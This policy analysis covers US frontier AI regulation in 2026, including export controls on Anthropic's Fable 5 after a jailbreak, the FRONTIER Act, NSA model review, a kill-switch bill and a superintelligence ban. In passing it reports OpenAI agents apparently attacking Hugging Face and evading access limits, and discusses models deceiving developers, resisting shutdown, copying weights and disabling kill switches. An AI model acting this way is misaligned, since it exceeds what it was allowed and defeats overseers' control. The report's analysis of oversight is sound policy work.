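Critics say that the government's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic shows two elements of a licensing system, officials who decide when a product may go on sale and a penalty for companies that do not wait. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but the request to do so came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress calls those controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

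Officials have sometimes talked the same way. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the executive order's process, and that the industry now knew it, according to S&P Global.

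The administration replies that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies choose whether to take part in tests and meetings. OpenAI also described its delay as voluntary. Altman said it was good that the government was testing new models, as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next round to go more smoothly. He may be sincere, but OpenAI has little reason to complain about the delay when it needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

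The other half of the defence is that the danger was real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so bypassing them matters far more than it would in a weaker system. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. On 12 June officials could not be sure how broadly the technique would work, and waiting for certainty would have left the model in public use. Anthropic also agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent and fair statutory process.

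The evidence for this order is much weaker. Anthropic reran the Amazon test on other models and found that every one it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in the result of its own test, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to be removed within 90 minutes.

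Part of the difficulty is that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. Commerce has reasons to want discretion, but it could have used a scale like this to explain why Fable had to be withdrawn while other models remained available.

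Kessler's testimony makes it hard to call participation fully voluntary, but the arrangement also falls somewhat short of licensing. A company with an ordinary licence knows what it had to prove and can usually rely on the permission afterwards, while Anthropic had no assurance of either.

### The Pentagon dispute and the risk of political abuse

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon when the letter arrived. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted their use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*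 (2026), and the litigation was still under way in June.

Some of the administration's critics saw the export controls as a continuation of its dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the ban and writing that each day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked" Anthropic out. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI met little political resistance when it updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos on 22 June.

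The administration's allies deny that the feud played any part. Sacks described the controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

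The government's request to OpenAI later that month makes a simple vendetta against Anthropic less likely, because it also slowed a company with which the government was on better terms. But the government made a request of OpenAI and negotiated, whereas it gave Anthropic an order. Early cooperation does not explain the difference, because Anthropic had also worked with the government before launch. If Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, as Sacks says, that would explain it.

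In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to respond, and whether they had tested other models against the same standard.

A president could abuse the same power against any developer. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. A president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested go ahead, or could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but to guard against abuse it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional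 override.

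## The FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. The bill would create a temporary power to restrict AI models and require written reasons, notice to Congress and a way to challenge its use in court. It would also make developers publish safety plans, hire auditors and report serious incidents. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill, and by 1 December Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

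Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and made a fortune from video games before he entered Congress. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet and noted that Trump had endorsed its sponsor several times.

### From a 269-page draft to a separate bill

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the pair released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, research and international cooperation, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its frontier rules applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year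 preemption of state laws* (2026).

Each of these companies would have had to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year and barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers.

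Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of the opposition concerned a clause that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

The draft's breadth was also a practical problem. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the House Science Committee had approved its share, but nothing had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party and went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

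In those seven weeks, the sponsors cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed these changes. The sponsors also gave the commerce secretary power to suspend a model in an emergency, which Trahan's account of the June draft does not mention, and replaced CAISI as the regulator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the July bill requires an IVO only for the very largest developers, leaves out the protection for whistleblowers, and makes the block on state laws permanent.

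### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run of that size, even if it never finishes.

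The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A company has to meet both tests to enter a higher tier, and it keeps all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
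| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; an annual audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by an IVO |

Take an invented developer, Corvane, which has trained a model above the compute threshold. Over the past three years it has earned $3 billion and spent $8 billion on AI. It easily passes the tests for a large frontier developer and fails both tests for a very large one. Once the deadlines have passed, Corvane must:

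- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has followed the framework;
- register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee and, if it is privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more;
- publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the day it is deployed;
- send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
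- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Corvane does not need an IVO, and even if it doubled its AI spending, it would not need one until its revenue passed $5 billion. Under the June draft, it would have needed one once it earned more than $500 million in a calendar year, which a company with $3 billion over three years has almost certainly done. The sponsors have therefore exempted a class of well-funded developers from the bill's most demanding form of oversight.

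The revenue test would also keep a research laboratory with no customers in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required, even if it had spent $20 billion on a single model. If the concern is what a model can do, its developer's sales are a poor guide to how much oversight it needs.

Obernolte argues that tiers put the burden where the danger is. In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, he says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" and gives developers clear rules. That is a good reason to exempt a start-up from annual audits, but it does not explain why a company like Corvane should escape an assessment that costs little compared with $8 billion of AI spending.

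Compute is harder to defend as a lasting measure of danger. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in hardware and algorithms, but may only raise them. The drafters presumably expected cheaper computing to push harmless models above the thresholds. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so dangerous models could fall below them. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halved every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and the bill would no longer cover a company that built a model with that ability. The secretary could not suspend the model either, because emergency orders apply only to frontier models.

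The threshold covers the leading companies, which use the most computation, but it can miss developers who later reproduce the same abilities with less computation and perhaps weaker safeguards. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by testing what a model can do, but the test is secret, so developers have to guess how it applies to them. Congress could keep the public threshold and let the Under Secretary lower it, or add a capability test for smaller models.

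### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill uses the usual thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

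Under these conditions, a model that helped thousands of criminals commit separate frauds would not qualify, however large the total losses, because no single incident would reach $1 billion. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The conditions also exclude risks from lawful federal activity, which would cover much military use.

The definition also leaves out information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI at issue. A developer therefore could not defend its model by pointing to a competitor's, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Fable 5 when it argued that other models could produce the same exploit code.

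### Safety frameworks and audits

A large developer must publish its first framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of entering the tier if that is later. It must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights and responds to incidents.

H.R. 9925 requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which guards against frameworks as bare as the one xAI publishes in California. The same deadline applies to the rules for IVOs and for deciding which changes to a model trigger a new report. That is a lot of work for a new office, and H.R. 9925 itself gives the office no appropriation, only registration fees to cover the cost of the register.

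The annual audit checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

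A company with a poor framework could pass the audit if it did what the framework promised. The audit would still catch a company that promised to delay dangerous releases and then did not. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

### Incident reports and the missing whistleblower protection

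Developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The bill lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

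Only one of these types of incident has to involve actual harm. The 72-hour period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the bill had been law and the attack had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced the bill, to report it. The June draft would have given it until 4 August. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that agents in a hacking test were doing roughly what it had asked, but against the wrong target. Any developer whose test went wrong could make the same argument, so the bill should define the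 term.

A developer that misses a deadline or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general can sue to collect it, and so can any state attorney general who has chosen to receive the reports. Trahan's office defended the same arrangement in the June draft, saying it keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Those states could still sue if an administration was on good terms with a developer and reluctant to sue it.

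Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because any member of the public, including an employee, may send the Under Secretary a confidential report about a critical safety incident.

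The channel is of limited use, though. It covers only incidents, so an engineer who knew that managers had skipped a promised safety test would have nothing to file until an incident occurred. The Under Secretary must read every report from a developer but may ignore reports from the public. Nothing in the bill stops a company from firing an engineer who files a report. The June draft forbade retaliation, and the sponsors could restore that clause without changing the rest of the bill.

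### Independent verification organisations

An auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, while an IVO judges whether those promises are good enough. Each very large developer must retain an auditor, give it unredacted records on request, and let it examine risks from internal use as well as public release.

The IVO reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the findings before the government sees them. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will act on any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must issue a further report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours so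 that the secretary can consider an emergency order.

Short of that extreme, an IVO has little power to make a developer change anything. The bill penalises a company that denies access, fails to respond or misrepresents its response. It contains no express penalty for rejecting a recommendation, and leaves the Under Secretary to set out the "circumstances mandating corrective action" in rules. A developer also does not need an IVO's approval before it releases a model.

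#### Can anyone audit the standard?

IVOs would assess developers against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets the standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A hypothetical example shows how hard this is to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits a year but could help someone start a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the annual probability of that pandemic is below 1%. An assessor who estimates 0.5% would approve the safeguards, while one who estimates 2% would reject them. Nobody has the data to determine which estimate is closer, because such a pandemic has never happened.

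The formula also allows more risk as a model's benefits grow. If the same model brought $500 billion of benefits, it would pass with almost a 10% chance of a pandemic every year. A cheap safeguard that cut the chance to 1% would then be optional, because the benefits would already outweigh the risk. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or how many dollars a life is worth.

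The FDA makes such judgements whenever it approves a drug, weighing benefits against risks, but it has trials in which researchers gave the drug to patients and counted what happened. An IVO can similarly check many of the inputs to the judgement, including whether the developer ran its tests properly, how long the safeguards hold up against skilled attackers, and how well the company protects the weights, but it cannot check the final judgement itself. The Under Secretary could make the standard workable by setting minimum requirements for assessments, for example that a safeguard must withstand a set number of hours of expert attack.

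ARI objects that the bill lets developers make the first decision about whether a risky release is worth it, when they have a strong incentive to say yes. ARI is right that developers decide first, because even a very large developer can release a model before its IVO has reported on it. ARI also credits the sponsors with giving the government power to halt the model afterwards.

#### Who pays, and who would do the work

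H.R. 9925 does not settle who pays an IVO. A developer must "retain" one, which suggests that the developer pays. The bill forbids linking an auditor's fee to its findings, but it has no similar ban for IVOs. It leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest and funding transparency.

The FRONTIER Act does contain other protections. An applicant must show its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and loses the licence if that independence is compromised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent.

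The problem is worse than in accounting because IVOs would have so few potential customers. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one, but only a handful of companies would be very large frontier developers, and an IVO might depend on one of them for most of its income. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers would remove most of the pressure.

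The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO the opposite incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had found the fault and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The safest course for an IVO is therefore to recommend a great many fixes, so that whatever goes wrong later is on the list, but this would bury the important recommendations among the trivial ones. Victims could rarely sue an IVO, because the bill makes it immune unless they can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

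Developers may have no IVO to hire at first. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has capacity for a client, so if no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins. If only one qualifies, every very large developer may have to compete for it. ARI expects the market to take years to develop, while the block on state laws would take effect immediately. ARI proposes that the government carry out the first assessments and gradually hand the work over to approved private bodies.

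Trahan's office argued in June that private organisations were "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and could draw on the same technologies as the developers they assess. The argument is plausible with regard to skill, especially given how poorly Congress has funded CAISI, but it does not address the incentives of an assessor whose client can replace it.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in all three tiers. An order could be limited to one group of users, one kind of use or one means of access. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement.

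The process has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing one, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

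Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The order lapses on 15 April unless he has issued a final one. At the hearing, Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal procurement rules, which use it for suspending contractors, define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar. The secretary may also appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

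A developer can challenge a final order in court, but it can challenge a provisional one only by claiming that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. Only the federal district court in Washington may hear a challenge to a final order. The court must move quickly, but it can overturn the order only if the secretary acted arbitrarily or broke the law, and the order normally stays in force while the case is pending. A draft bill from Anthropic would instead require a judge to order any suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

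The June ban on Anthropic's models is the obvious test case for the bill's emergency orders. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so the ban would have fitted within a provisional order and ended before any court could ordinarily review it. Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill, because it would have had a written statement of the danger, conditions for lifting the order, the government's evidence and a hearing with a deadline. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The public might have learned nothing, because the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders.

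The bill makes emergency orders the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause in the same terms. The clause answers Bullock's objection to improvised powers, but it may not stop the secretary from using export controls instead. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that catastrophic risk had nothing to do with it. Because the clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" on the ground of catastrophic risk, a court could look beyond the stated reason, but the developer would have to persuade it to do so.

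The emergency power has two gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. A model about to help someone kill 20 people would not trigger the power. An order also binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not bind an unconnected person running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model alone.

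#### The cost of defying an order

A developer that ignores an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. If it defies a provisional order for the full 45 days and the government treats this as one continuing violation, it can owe at most $450 million (45 × $10 million).

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine would equal roughly two and a half days of revenue. Over the 45 days, the company would take in about $8 billion and owe less than 6% of it. Selling the model and paying the fine would be profitable if the model earned even a tenth of its developer's revenue. Corvane, with about $1 billion a year, would lose more than five months of revenue. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. Setting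 the fine as a share of revenue would correct that.

Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, can also go to prison for up to ten years. The attorney general can obtain an injunction without proving the irreparable harm that courts usually require.

### Trahan's revision and a second House proposal

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would replace the block on state laws with a federal minimum standard, so more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November.

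*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting on two more changes. The new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people. H.R. 9925 already covers developers' internal use of their models, but it has no duty specific to recursive self-improvement. Politico also reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

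In September he had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The midterm elections on 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. H.R. 9925 will expire with the present Congress, and next year Trahan's party will control which bills reach the floor. A Republican co-author will matter less for getting a House vote but more afterwards, because Trump can veto whatever passes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on frontier developers have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

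Sponsors have responded to critics mostly by redrafting. After the June draft they shortened the reporting deadline and added the emergency power, and Trahan's floor addresses the main objection. Neither the published reports of her revision nor the sponsors' statements on H.R. 9925 explain how an IVO should weigh benefits against catastrophes, or why the compute threshold can only rise.

In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name. The House outline is at an earlier stage than H.R. 9925, which already has statutory text with fixed thresholds, deadlines and penalties. But it has a Republican co-author, while Trahan may soon lose hers. Beyer also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has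 more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills.

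## Bills for mandatory government review, shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence

The American AI Security Act would require developers to let the NSA examine their most powerful models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The bill would make developers wait for that examination, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they can release a model unless officials find an imminent danger.

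Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill keeps the order's examiner and 30-day review but makes both compulsory.

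### How the NSA would review a model

The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

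The NSA would then have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The executive order covers only the cyber threats. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reports that the agency could extend the review once, by another 30 days.

The developer generally could not deploy the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. This comes close to a veto, because if the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody knew how to build, the model would stay off the market even though no official had formally refused permission.

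If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. The FDA has a similar default for early drug trials, which a company may begin 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency orders a hold. But the FDA must approve a drug before it goes on general sale, and releasing an AI model is more like a sale than a trial because the model can reach millions of people at once.

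The default protects developers from agency delays, but a shortage of examiners would let models go on sale without a completed review. If the NSA had two teams and each review took the full 60 days, it could finish about 12 reviews a year. If six developers each submitted a new or substantially modified model every three months, the NSA would receive 24, and half of them could go on sale before it finished reviewing them. An overstretched agency might also send every developer the same list of recommendations just before the deadline. Congress could discourage this by requiring the NSA to tie each recommendation to something it had found in the model.

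The bill went to the House committees on Intelligence and on Energy and Commerce. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in January. Gottheimer has said the next Congress could act early on national security and critical infrastructure.

### Earlier proposals by Hawley and Blumenthal

Proposals for compulsory federal approval predate Mythos. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. Congress did not turn the framework into law.

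Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose text appears on Congress.wiki. It would have given the energy secretary 90 days to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would have had to supply detailed information about a system's training and architecture, and could not have deployed the system without complying. Violations would have carried a fine of at least $1 million a day.

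The 2025 bill would have banned deployment only if the developer failed to comply with the programme, so a company that handed over everything officials asked for could still have released a model that performed badly. On this point the bill was weaker than both the 2023 framework and the American AI Security Act, although its fine gave it more force than today's voluntary review. A 2026 draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican like Hawley, also contains a mandatory evaluation programme with the same name.

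In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review before release to qualify for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. An administration could begin this without waiting for Congress, but a developer that cared little about government business could ignore it.

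### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the companies it covers to maintain a "technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring. The secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to a news report posted by Lieu's office. The order could restrict a model without shutting it down completely (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

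The duty to maintain a shutdown capability matters as much as the power to order a shutdown, because a suspension order under this bill or the FRONTIER Act achieves little if the developer cannot find and stop every running copy of the model. Stopping a chatbot on the developer's own servers is fairly simple, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed.

Agents are harder to stop because they can start other programs and hold passwords to outside services. A useful kill switch would have to end their tasks, cancel their passwords and cut their network connections. It would also have to run on systems the agents could not reach, or an agent that is good at hacking might disable it. One of Lieu's arguments for the bill was that powerful systems can "resist human intervention".

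Accounts of the bill differ on when the secretary could act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a power over systems that officials consider capable of causing catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring describes a power to order a shutdown after systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Officials could stop a model because of a test result under the broader power, but might have to wait for a disaster under the narrower one.

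Even with the broader power, Homeland Security would have acted too late in July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible for attacking Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A kill switch therefore depends on monitoring that detects the danger while it can still be stopped.

Congress would also have to reconcile the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which makes the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way the federal government can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If both passed unchanged, a developer could challenge an order from Homeland Security by citing that clause.

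#### What a shutdown can achieve after someone copies the weights

The developer's kill switch works only on machines the developer controls. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights, or an AI agent that had copied them to a server elsewhere.

Developers cannot reliably shut down open-weight models once they are released, because users can run their own copies. A developer could program the model to require permission from a central server each time it starts, but users could delete that check. If Congress applied the shutdown duty strictly, it would effectively ban the release of the most capable open-weight models, because their developers could not comply. Congress could exempt these models, but the law would then not cover the ones that officials are least able to stop.

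A shutdown would still be worth ordering after a theft, because it would stop the original system from doing further damage or making more copies. The thief would also need a large number of expensive chips to run a frontier model for many users, so Congress could require American cloud companies to cut off customers who run a stolen model. This would not affect a foreign government with its own data centres.

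Shutting down a model also does not undo what it has already done. Turning off Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the systems running it. The kill switch works best when the developer notices an incident early, while it is still confined to the developer's own computers. Securing the weights would do more to keep a shutdown possible than any improvement to the switch.

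### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, immediately pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license advanced models once the pause ended.

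The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

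The change could determine whether the bill bans artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the first definition would probably have banned Astra permanently, while the second would leave it legal unless it also surpassed people in most domains.

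#### Whether current models already meet parts of the definition

According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include other abilities. The table compares the criteria with what developers and the bill's sponsors have said about existing models.

| Criterion | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Exceeds human performance across most domains | Disputed; Brockman's claim about Astra concerns AGI, which is a lower bar |
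| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No demonstration; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could be able to lead a takeover of the internet within six to 12 months |
| Can accelerate AI research and development | The sponsors themselves say that models can automate research to build smarter AI |
| Can enter secured systems without authorisation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed a case |
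| Can keep operating when a person tries to shut it down | Weak; the agents in July evaded limits on what they could reach, which is different from surviving a shutdown |

Existing models therefore meet at least one of these criteria and arguably two. If any one were enough, the permanent ban would already apply to products on sale. The sponsors' release suggests a milder result, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as hacking without authorisation or subverting shutdown commands, and require destruction only for superintelligence itself. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also describes restrictions on dangerous abilities separately from the ban. On that reading, developers could keep existing models but would have to make them safer.

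Removing such an ability would be difficult, however, because hacking and repairing security holes draw on the same knowledge. A developer might have to damage a useful product to comply.

The main definition is hard to apply because "human performance" could mean that of an average person or of the best specialist, and somebody has to list the domains. If the department chose 20 domains, a model that surpassed people in ten would be legal, but an update that let it surpass them in an eleventh would make it illegal for anyone to own. The developer might not discover that it had built a banned system until it tested the finished update.

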